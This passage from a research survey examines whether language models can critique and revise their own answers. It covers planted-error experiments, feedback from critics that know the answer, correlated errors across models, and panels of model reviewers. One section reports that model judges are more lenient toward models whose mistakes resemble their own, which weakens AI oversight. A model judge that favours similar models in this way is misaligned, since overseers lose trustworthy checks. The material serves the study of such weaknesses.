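A critic in a revision loop has to do more than a verifier, because the reviser must then produce a better answer. If the reviser changes only the answers that the critic rejects, the fix rate can't exceed 1 − *w*, and the break rate can't exceed 1 − *t*. A critic that accepts 71 per cent of wrong answers, like the average self-checker in Jin and colleagues' study, limits the fix rate to 29 per cent. The actual fix rate can be much lower. When Jin and colleagues fed each model's verdict and explanation back to it over five turns, it corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 per cent of its initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

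A different model might also find different faults, which verdicts alone wouldn't reveal. In Song's test with planted errors in code and documents, two reviews by the same model both found 52 per cent of the errors that either found, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for reviews by different models. This comparison is descriptive, and the models also differed in ability, but it fits the idea that outside critics notice some errors that the author model tends to miss.

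A model can also detect an error and fail to repair it. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, Gemini repaired only about a fifth of the wrong answers it had rejected. If revision corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates among the rejected answers in the worked example, the better verifier would raise accuracy from 60 to about 66 per cent, whereas the formula gives 87 per cent for unlimited resampling.

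## Experiments with planted errors and with feedback known to be right

A second model has different knowledge from the author model, and it is not critiquing a rationale it has just written. If only the second difference mattered, users could get the same benefit by pasting the answer into a new conversation with the author model. To separate the two effects, researchers plant an error and show it to the same model in different places. Other experiments give the author model feedback known to be right, to test whether it can use a good critique.

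### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user or from the model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui put a wrong answer in the model's own message and let the model continue from there. Tsui also put the same wrong answer in the user's message and had the model reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. The model stopped without correcting the error when it was in its own message, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

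Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and the third has 448 solutions to harder maths problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. The self-correction blind spot compares a model's accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own message) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

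A value of 0 means that the location of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model recovers only from errors in the user's message. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. These are their average accuracies, in per cent:

| Questions | Error in own message | Same error in user's message | Error in own message, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
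| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Four models tested on logical deduction and on tracking swapped objects had a similar average blind spot, 62.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger proprietary model, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent on the three original sets.

When the error is in the user's message, the model has to reply and can do so by solving the problem again, but when the error is in its own message, nobody has asked for a check and the answer often looks finished. Self-refinement includes a request for a critique, so it also requires a reply. The result therefore does not show that models asked to check their work miss two thirds of the errors they would catch in someone else's.

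The last column of the table suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer makes the model keep writing, and it cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. "But" and "However" helped less, with accuracies of 61.1 and 60.2 per cent on GSM8K.

However, the label on the message also has an effect. Tsui measured how the activations of two small models (the numbers a network computes as it reads) differed between the two conditions at the end of the error. Subtracting this difference while the error was in the model's own message raised accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9 to 31.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.0 to 60.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work by a different mechanism. Even this experiment can't separate the effect of who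 wrote the text from the effect of whose turn it is to write, because the label changes both.

#### Training data and reasoning models

Tsui argues that ordinary chat models have the blind spot because they have seen few examples of an answer that goes wrong and then recovers. In five training sets for such models, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, almost none of them mathematical, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent.

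Most of that reduction came from the trained model's GSM8K accuracy rising from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent when the error was in its own message. The rest came from its accuracy falling from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent when the error was in the user's message.

Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they are more accurate when the error is in their own message than when it is in the user's. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples reached 91.6 per cent on GSM8K with the error in its own message and 88.9 per cent with it in the user's. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without a reasoning phase. With the error in its own message, its average accuracy was 11.7 per cent without the reasoning phase and 84.3 per cent with it. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without the reasoning phase to 86.8 per cent.

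In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) planted errors in the middle of a model's reasoning instead of at the end of an answer. They took correct reasoning by nine open reasoning models, inserted a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact at one of five points, and had each model continue from there eight times. In most settings, the models still got a majority of the eight answers right on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and errors planted earlier did more damage. Recovering from a disruption could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

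Rewording the reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy, apparently because the new wording contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "let me check". This fits Tsui's result with "Wait".

### Planted errors and real errors

A planted error usually interrupts a solution that the model could have completed. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and most of Tsui's models can solve most GSM8K questions. A model's real errors are on questions it has just failed, so they are harder for it to correct, wherever the text containing them appears.

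Tsui also tested three small models on their own uncorrected errors. When shown these errors in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9 per cent of 274 mathematical errors in one collection, or 12.4 per cent with olympiad problems excluded. It had corrected 65.2 per cent of the errors planted in GSM8K solutions.

If a model starts at 80 per cent accuracy and corrects a tenth of its errors in a new conversation, its accuracy rises by at most two percentage points. Changing 2.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

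Models can sometimes correct more than a tenth of their own errors. Tsui treats that figure as a lower bound on the errors that a model knew enough to catch, and the wording of the request can affect how many it fixes. Llama3-8B fixed almost half of its GSM8K errors when Yang and colleagues only asked the question again. Larger models may also correct more of their own errors.

### Review in a fresh conversation

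Song's experiment with errors in code and documents is closer to ordinary practice, because Song asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a review both when it could see the earlier conversation and when it could not. The experiment is small and includes no mathematics. Review without the earlier conversation clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, but did not clearly beat a single review there.

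Each piece of work contained five planted errors. A fresh review and a single review in the original conversation both found 1.4 of them on average, but the fresh review raised 3.1 false alarms and the review in the original conversation raised 4.2. A second review in the same conversation found slightly fewer errors than the first and raised slightly more false alarms. The fresh review's small advantage was in raising fewer false alarms. It should have found more errors if, as Song had proposed, the conversation history biases a reviewer towards approving its own work.

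The first version of Song's paper reported a significant advantage for fresh review over a single self-review, but that result came from the first of three runs, where fresh review had an F1 score of 37.2 and self-review had 25.7. In the second run, self-review was ahead by 28.6 to 25.0. Song later excluded the third run of self-review because 92 per cent of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that produced the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output. The advantage is not significant without that run (*p* = 0.26), though it would be if the run were included (*p* = 0.043).

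The advantage over a second review in the same conversation remained significant after the correction (*p* = 0.004), although those two sets of reviews also differed in language. Song also tested a fresh reviewer that saw the original instructions. It scored 23.8, no better than the 28.6 scored by the fresh reviewer that didn't see them. The results therefore give some reason to avoid repeated reviews in one conversation, but they don't establish that a review in a fresh conversation is better than the first review.

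### Finding an error and correcting it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models find errors and, separately, how well they correct them. They collected 2,186 rationales by PaLM 2, a Google model, on five tasks: sorting words, tracking swapped objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked it in the fifth.

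Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 per cent correct. PaLM 2, which had written the rationales, got at most 24.7 per cent, and GPT-3.5 got 14.8 per cent. An outside critic could therefore be much better or clearly worse than the author at finding errors, depending on its ability. Tyen and colleagues warn that PaLM 2's score may be biased, because they had selected the rationales by whether its answers were right.

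"LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" reports that telling a model where its first mistake was, and having it try again from that point, raised accuracy on all five tasks. The paper concludes that self-correction was failing because models couldn't find their mistakes. But the location also reveals that there is a mistake, so a model given it leaves sound rationales alone. In four of the tasks, 85 per cent of the rationales had wrong answers, so there were few right answers to lose. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models could repair errors, but it made the task easier than it would be after a real critique.

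Newer models are much better at finding errors of this kind. Von Recum and colleagues gave the same test to several reasoning models, and OpenAI's o3 located between 64 and 92 per cent of the errors, depending on the task. GPT-4 had located 17 to 62 per cent when it read the whole rationale at once. GPT-4 did better on most tasks when it judged one step at a time, and reached 90.7 per cent on object tracking when it also reasoned about each step. But its best scores for arithmetic and brackets were only about 44 per cent, compared with 91.0 and 88.7 for o3.

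#### What correct feedback adds

If strong models can find most planted errors by themselves, outside feedback should help them less than it helps weak ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) confirmed this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, maths and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer. Gemini reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. A model then revised each answer with or without feedback about the error.

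Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3 per cent of the answers without feedback and 95.6 per cent with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with it. Correct feedback thus raised the repair rate by 9 points for Gemini and 35 for Qwen. Every answer contained an error, so false alarms could not lower either model's score. Gemini had also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

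The researchers repeated the test with users' complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable because the automatic grader often disagreed with human annotators on the real complaints.

The study also found that asking another model which revision is better can make a useful critique look useless. When Gemini had repaired a planted error only when given feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired answer just 54.6 per cent of the time. Questions with known answers avoid this problem.

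### Feedback from a critic that knows the answer

Planted errors are small departures from good answers. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave feedback on models' real errors, using a critic that knew the correct answer. When the author model answers a question incorrectly, the critic explains which step failed or how to reach the right answer, and the author model tries again, for up to ten rounds. The author model never revises right answers, so the break rate is zero by design.

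The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw all earlier attempts and feedback. It also saw a full worked solution for the AIME, MATH and GPQA questions and the two multiplication tasks. A program removed the final answer from the feedback but left the intermediate steps, so the critic could explain most of the solution. For multiplication, the program also removed the partial products. The author models were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

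The nine tasks were two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and 500 problems from MATH), two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, the harder MMLU Pro, and GPQA), and two multiplication tasks. In the multiplication tasks, models multiplied five-digit numbers, using the ordinary rules in one and the rules of base 16 in the other.

Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. The ceiling can be below 100 per cent because some feedback was faulty. Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the ceiling on every task. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 per cent below it on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA. Both Claude models scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary multiplication, but no model exceeded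 20 per cent when multiplying under the rules of base 16.

#### How much the content of the feedback matters

The researchers also tried two other kinds of feedback with the Llama models. In one, they told the author model only that its answer was wrong. In the other, they gave it the correct answer and any worked solution, and it wrote its own feedback to use in its next attempt. Final accuracy was lowest when the models were told only that they were wrong, higher with their own feedback, and highest with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini.

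The model critiquing itself and the outside critic both knew the right answer, so the outside critic's advantage can't have come from being better at noticing wrong answers. It must have come from what it wrote about the error or the solution. However, the outside critic was also chosen for its strength, so the result doesn't show that a different model of equal ability would do better than self-critique.

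Llama 4 Maverick scored highest of the three Llama models. On AIME 2024, it reached 73.3 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback and 46.7 per cent when told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On GPQA, the corresponding scores were 96.5 and 85.9 per cent.

The lower GPQA figure is surprising because the questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Maverick had ten rounds and still missed 14 per cent of the questions. Jiang and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions models often returned to the same one or two options. Models could avoid this mistake without understanding a complicated critique.

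#### Is it resistance?

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the causes of the two Claude models' failures on four of the tasks. It attributed 62.8 to 100 per cent of the failures to the author model not following sound feedback, and up to 31 per cent to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the classifications they checked.

"Resistance" is a broad label for these failures, because a model may acknowledge that a step is wrong and still be unable to correct it. The failures on the base-16 task look more like a lack of ability than a rejection of the feedback.

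Some answer keys may also be wrong. In one published example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties of it. After critical feedback that didn't name another crop, the model chose wheat again. Most histories of the Green Revolution begin with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the model was arguably right to keep its answer.

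### Possible causes and attempted remedies

Jiang and colleagues looked for properties of models or questions that would predict these failures. To measure confidence, they had the model answer each question 50 times after feedback and grouped the responses by final answer. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th answer, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is zero when all 50 responses agree and about 0.69 when they are evenly divided between two answers. The model eventually corrected almost none of its wrong answers at the lowest entropy, but between 40% and 80% of them at higher values. An earlier abstract of the paper listed overconfidence among the causes the researchers had ruled out, but the published abstract by Jiang and colleagues reports that high confidence predicts resistance to feedback.

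The relationship doesn't prove that confidence makes a model ignore feedback. Because the procedure stops at the first correct answer, a model whose answers vary can also succeed by chance, while one that always gives the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of being right, at least one of nine further attempts will be right 87 per cent of the time, even without help from the critic.

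Other explanations fit the results less well. On PopQA, Llama 3.3's accuracy showed no consistent relationship with how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages, a rough measure of how familiar a subject would be from training. The number of reasoning steps a problem required also had little effect. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the difficulty depends on more than the questions themselves. If one author model still gets a question wrong after ten rounds of good feedback, another model may be able to correct the answer, which is a reason to consider changing the reviser as well as the critic.

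The models' own reports did not help predict failure. They answered yes more than 95 per cent of the time when asked whether they understood the feedback, and about as often when asked whether they would update their view of the problem, but they then frequently gave another wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, by 0.15 each round had little effect. They then also sampled 25 answers per round and discarded any whose final answer had already failed. This improved scores on both multiple-choice and open questions, but the models still fell short of their ceilings. A GPQA question has only three other options after a wrong first answer, so the shortfall suggests that all 25 samples sometimes repeated options that had already failed. The researchers suggest that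 training would be a better remedy, but they did not test it.

### What a fresh conversation can replace, and what weak revision costs

A fresh conversation can keep a model's text from appearing as its own, which is one benefit of using a second model. For chat models without reasoning training, this benefit is large when the error is simple and nobody has asked for a check. But adding "Wait" provides most of it without a new conversation, and an ordinary request for a critique probably provides much of it too. Reasoning models have little of this blind spot for their own errors.

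The benefit on real errors appears to be much smaller. Even when Tang and colleagues presented each model's solution as a student's work, self-critique lowered the average accuracy of five of the six models. In the verifier experiments, models still accepted their own errors too readily when authorship was hidden. A fresh conversation can't remove the disadvantage that remains when a model doesn't know the work is its own.

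Most of a second model's advantage on real maths errors therefore probably comes from its ability or from making different mistakes than the author model. This is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test would give the same maths drafts to the author model in the original conversation, to the author model in a fresh one, and to an outside critic, and would have the author model revise the drafts each time.

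The author model's ability to use feedback then limits what any critic can achieve. Apart from Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment started at roughly 20 to 35 per cent on AIME. Maverick finished at 73.3 per cent after up to ten rounds with a critic that knew the solution. If it started in that range, it corrected 59 to 67 per cent of its wrong answers.

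Suppose an author model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and a critic identifies 80 per cent of the wrong answers without any false alarms. Accuracy would reach 92 per cent if the author model repaired every answer the critic rejected, but only about 80 per cent if it repaired 63 per cent of them. This 12-point difference would remain however well the critic explained the errors. A better author model or easier questions would reduce it, as the high repair rates for planted errors suggest.

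Critiques written without an answer key lead to fewer corrections than feedback known to be right. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, Gemini corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b had rejected, and about a fifth of those that Gemini itself had rejected. Gemini did the revising in both cases, so either gpt-oss-20b's critiques were more useful or the errors it caught were easier to fix.

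## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

An outside critic's advantage may come partly from making different mistakes than the author model. Researchers can study how much models' mistakes differ by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers, without collecting any critiques.

Suppose an author model gets 100 questions wrong, and a critic checks each answer by solving the question itself and comparing. The critic gets 60 of the questions right, so it disagrees with the author and can supply the correct answer. On another 16, it reaches a different wrong answer, so the disagreement reveals a problem that the critic cannot correct. On the remaining 24, it gives the same wrong answer as the author, so comparing answers cannot expose those errors.

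A critic can sometimes spot a faulty step in a question it can't solve, so it may still catch some of the 24. But Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers often work by comparing solutions. The overlap is probably greatest when a model checks its own work, since the models in Jin and colleagues' experiment usually reached the same or a compatible wrong answer when they solved a question again.

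### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on a large scale. (They are a different team from the one that shuffled critiques between writing tasks.) For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In the invented count, this rate is 24/40, or 0.60.

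The average rate was also 0.60 on Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for random choice. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the random rate.

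A regression separated the effects of accuracy and shared origin. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13.5 points higher than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 6.6, and a shared base architecture added 7.6.

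Some pairs of models made the same mistakes much more often than their origins would suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A critic from another developer may therefore still make the same errors as the model it critiques.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because their wrong answers were marked correct wherever they matched its mistakes. It underrated more accurate models, because they lost marks for correctly answering questions that the key had wrong.

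Shared errors may rise with accuracy even if models aren't becoming more alike. The questions that accurate models still miss may have one especially tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key, in which case two models that both answer correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

### A measure that adjusts for chance agreement

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that adjusts for this, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected for two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

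If *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the models give to option *o*, then

observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*).

Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and *k* the number of options. Then

chance agreement = *P*₁*P*₂ + (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) × the average of 1/(*k* − 1), and

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

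A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a value of 1 means they agree completely.

For the invented count, suppose the author and the critic each answer 400 of 500 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. Both are wrong on 40 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those. Both are therefore right on 340. Observed agreement is 364/500, or 0.728. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653, which gives a CAPA of about 0.22.

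Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

They also gave nine models free-text answers from 39 models to judge without an answer key. The judges were more lenient towards models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen.

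### What the two measures miss

The two measures can rank the same critics in opposite orders. In this invented example, two critics check the author model described above, and all three models have an accuracy of 80 per cent on the 500 questions:

| | Also wrong on the author's 100 errors | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both err | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
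| Critic B | 70 | 24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Either critic's disagreement with the author exposes 76 of the author's errors, but A answers 60 of the questions correctly and B only 30. Agreement when both err ranks A as more similar to the author, because it ignores how often the two models fail on the same questions. CAPA ranks B as more similar, which is more useful here. However, it combines shared right and wrong answers in a single number, so it can't show how many errors would go unnoticed. For full precision, it also needs the models' probabilities, which many developers don't publish.

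Critic A is as accurate as B but shares fewer of the author's errors, so it must make more errors on the questions that the author got right. It is wrong on 60 of these, compared with 30 for B. If the critic's answer replaced the author's every time, accuracy would be 80 per cent with either critic. Different mistakes therefore make improvement possible, but accuracy rises only if the reviser can, more often than not, tell which of two conflicting answers is right.

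### Hard questions or related models?

Neither measure accounts for some questions being harder than others. Unrelated models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes them look similar. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a statistical model from educational testing. This statistical model estimates each language model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, then predicts how often the language models would be right if nothing else linked them. With difficulty included, most of the excess correlation shrank considerably, and some of it became slightly negative.

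Zinner (2026) found a similar result on 27,842 questions in the self-published study *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation remaining after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018.

This adjustment can also hide real similarity, because it infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method treated questions that all of them missed as very hard and found almost no correlation between the models. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other developers' models. They could not tell whether the models on Helm are independent or too alike for the method to detect the correlation. The more varied Hugging Face models clustered more by developer and model family than by their strengths in particular subjects, so shared origin seems to matter there.

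Goel and colleagues had argued that question difficulty was not an important factor in why similarity rises with models' ability, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Jo and colleagues instead asked how much similarity there is beyond what difficulty would produce.

The cause of a shared error affects which replacement critic might help, though not whether the original critic misses the error. If both models chose a tempting wrong option because the question was too hard, a more able critic might catch the error, but another critic of the same ability probably wouldn't. If they share a misconception from similar training, an equally able critic that was trained differently might be enough.

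Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline on ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. They had 38 models answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question led models to the same wrong answer, and then measured how much the pair agreed beyond that estimate. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected.

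They also tried to predict this overlap from unrelated text. They compressed two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, which takes less space if the texts share patterns, and adjusted for character frequency. Excess agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for those with the least similar. The link was weak, and it was clear on only four of the ten benchmarks when each was considered separately.

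Similarity of meaning did not predict shared errors once the researchers controlled for the models' ability. This gives more reason to doubt that similarity between solutions, which Lu and colleagues measured, explains how useful a verifier is. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models with dissimilar text improves the final answers.

#### The same model compared with another model

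*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares the errors in two attempts by one model with the errors in attempts by different models. This comparison is important for choosing between self-critique and an outside critic. The task was Fermi estimation, which asks for rough estimates of quantities. On four data sets, the errors in two estimates by one model had correlations of 0.91, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73. For estimates by different models, the correlations were 0.59, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.37, in the same order. Different models' errors were thus less similar, but far from independent. These were small models making estimates, and the gap may be different for worked solutions.

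In that study, errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them when models judged labels for online shop products. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a family effect in one set of judgements, but model family did not explain most of the shared errors. A critic from another family is a reasonable default, but its benefit depends on the task.

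### Shared errors in maths, science and law

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests, where two wrong models have few wrong answers to choose from. Wrong answers to maths problems can take many values, so careless mistakes should match less often. Consistent with this, four models from different families in *LLMs as a Jury* all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions, but to none of 530 maths problems. However, agreement among four models is a much stricter condition than agreement between an author and one critic, so pairs may well have shared some maths errors.

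The researchers regard four of the six GPQA cases as genuine shared errors. In chemistry, for example, all four models named the right product of a reaction but did not describe its three-dimensional structure, as the answer key required. The models shared a convention or an assumption in these cases, so a critic that repeated the calculation would not have helped.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some errors on GPQA and gave these wrong answers with high confidence. The evidence is weak because it covers only 46 questions, but it suggests that low confidence won't reliably identify errors that models share.

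In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not received or a ruling issued after their training. A critic that lacked the same information could not have corrected those answers reliably.

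At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what the models know, or that a suitable critic nearly always exists. A user would also still have to work out which model to believe.

### Panels of model reviewers

The most recent large study of shared errors concerns reviews of research papers, not reasoning benchmarks. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the results with the human reviews, rebuttals, discussions and final decisions.

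Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors. Even the models' combined reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Discussion did not remove the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

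This study counts departures from human opinion as errors, but the models may partly share a different standard for good papers. Humans also disagree a great deal with one another. In a sample of 60 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.14 between human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.49 between those of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaging scores cancels out much of the disagreement among humans but can't remove a bias that all the models share. Taste matters less in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of reviewers' opinions.

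Model reviewers seem to complement each other more in tests where the errors are known. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so the others caught 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, and using more systems would probably produce more of them.

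### Strong critics with correlated errors

Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at verifying answers from other model families. This can be consistent with the finding that stronger models share more of their errors, because a critic's skill helps it catch more of the errors it doesn't share with the model it checks.

Let *q* be the share of the author's errors on which the critic is also wrong, and *r* the rate at which the two give the same answer when both are wrong. Checking for disagreement then misses a share *qr* of the author's errors. For the first critic in the invented count, this is 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 per cent. Suppose a stronger critic is wrong on only 20 of the author's 100 errors but gives the same wrong answer on 80 per cent of those. It misses 16 errors instead of 24, despite its higher agreement rate, and answers 80 of the questions correctly instead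 of 60.

The outcome changes if the author model is also strong, because its remaining errors are mostly on hard questions. If the same critic fails on 60 of 100 such errors and the agreement rate stays at 80 per cent, checking for disagreement misses 48 of them. Many of the author models that strong verifiers checked in Lu and colleagues' experiment were weaker than the verifier, so the favourable result mainly reflects the easier case. A more able critic is probably the best choice for a weak author model, even if their errors overlap. If the author is one of the strongest models, there may be no much more able critic, and an equally able one that makes different errors would be more useful.

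## Studies of models trained to critique

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers prompted an ordinary model to find fault with an answer. A developer can also train a model as a critic, for instance by rewarding it whenever its critique leads the author model to a right answer. The critic can start as a copy of the author model. If the copy becomes a much better critic after training, the improvement can't come from a second model with different knowledge. Training may still have made the copy better at solving the problems, which is harder to rule out.

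### Learning from written critiques

The earliest trained critics learned by imitation. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) reports that REFINER (Paul and colleagues, 2023) used critiques built from templates, while many other early methods copied critiques from stronger models.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used one model, the author, to reason and revise, and another only to criticise. To train the critic, they needed solutions with known mistakes. They made some by raising the randomness of a model's output from a chosen step onwards, and others by telling the model to insert a particular kind of error. GPT-4o, given a correct solution for reference, then wrote the critiques. The author model revised each wrong solution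 ten times, and a critique went into the training set only if more than three revisions were right. The full set has 76,321 examples.

In one published example, the task was to find how many positive whole numbers *x* make *x*² + 4*x* + 4 less than 20. The author model rewrote the condition as (*x* + 2)² < 16 and answered 5. The critique usefully pointed out that the right-hand side should have stayed at 20, but it also gave the correct answer, 2. An author model could copy the 2 without understanding the mistake, and the critique would still be counted as leading to a correct revision. Rewarding any critic for correct revisions therefore gives it an incentive to reveal the answer.

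### A small author model with a strong verifier

Zhang and colleagues asked how much help small models need from stronger ones. They had Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B each critique its own wrong answers using a correct solution as a reference, and kept the critiques that led to correct revisions. They then trained each model on its own critiques, so that it learned to critique and revise without seeing a solution.

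A separate verifier decided which answers needed revision. It was either a copy of the small model trained to predict whether an answer is right, GPT-4, or the answer key. GPT-4 only passed judgement, so the small model couldn't copy an answer from it. These are Gemma's accuracies, in per cent:

| Questions | First answer | Own verifier | GPT-4 as verifier | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.3 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
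| MATH (181 of the easiest problems) | 27.1 | 27.1 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| QASC (school science) | 65.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 77.3 |

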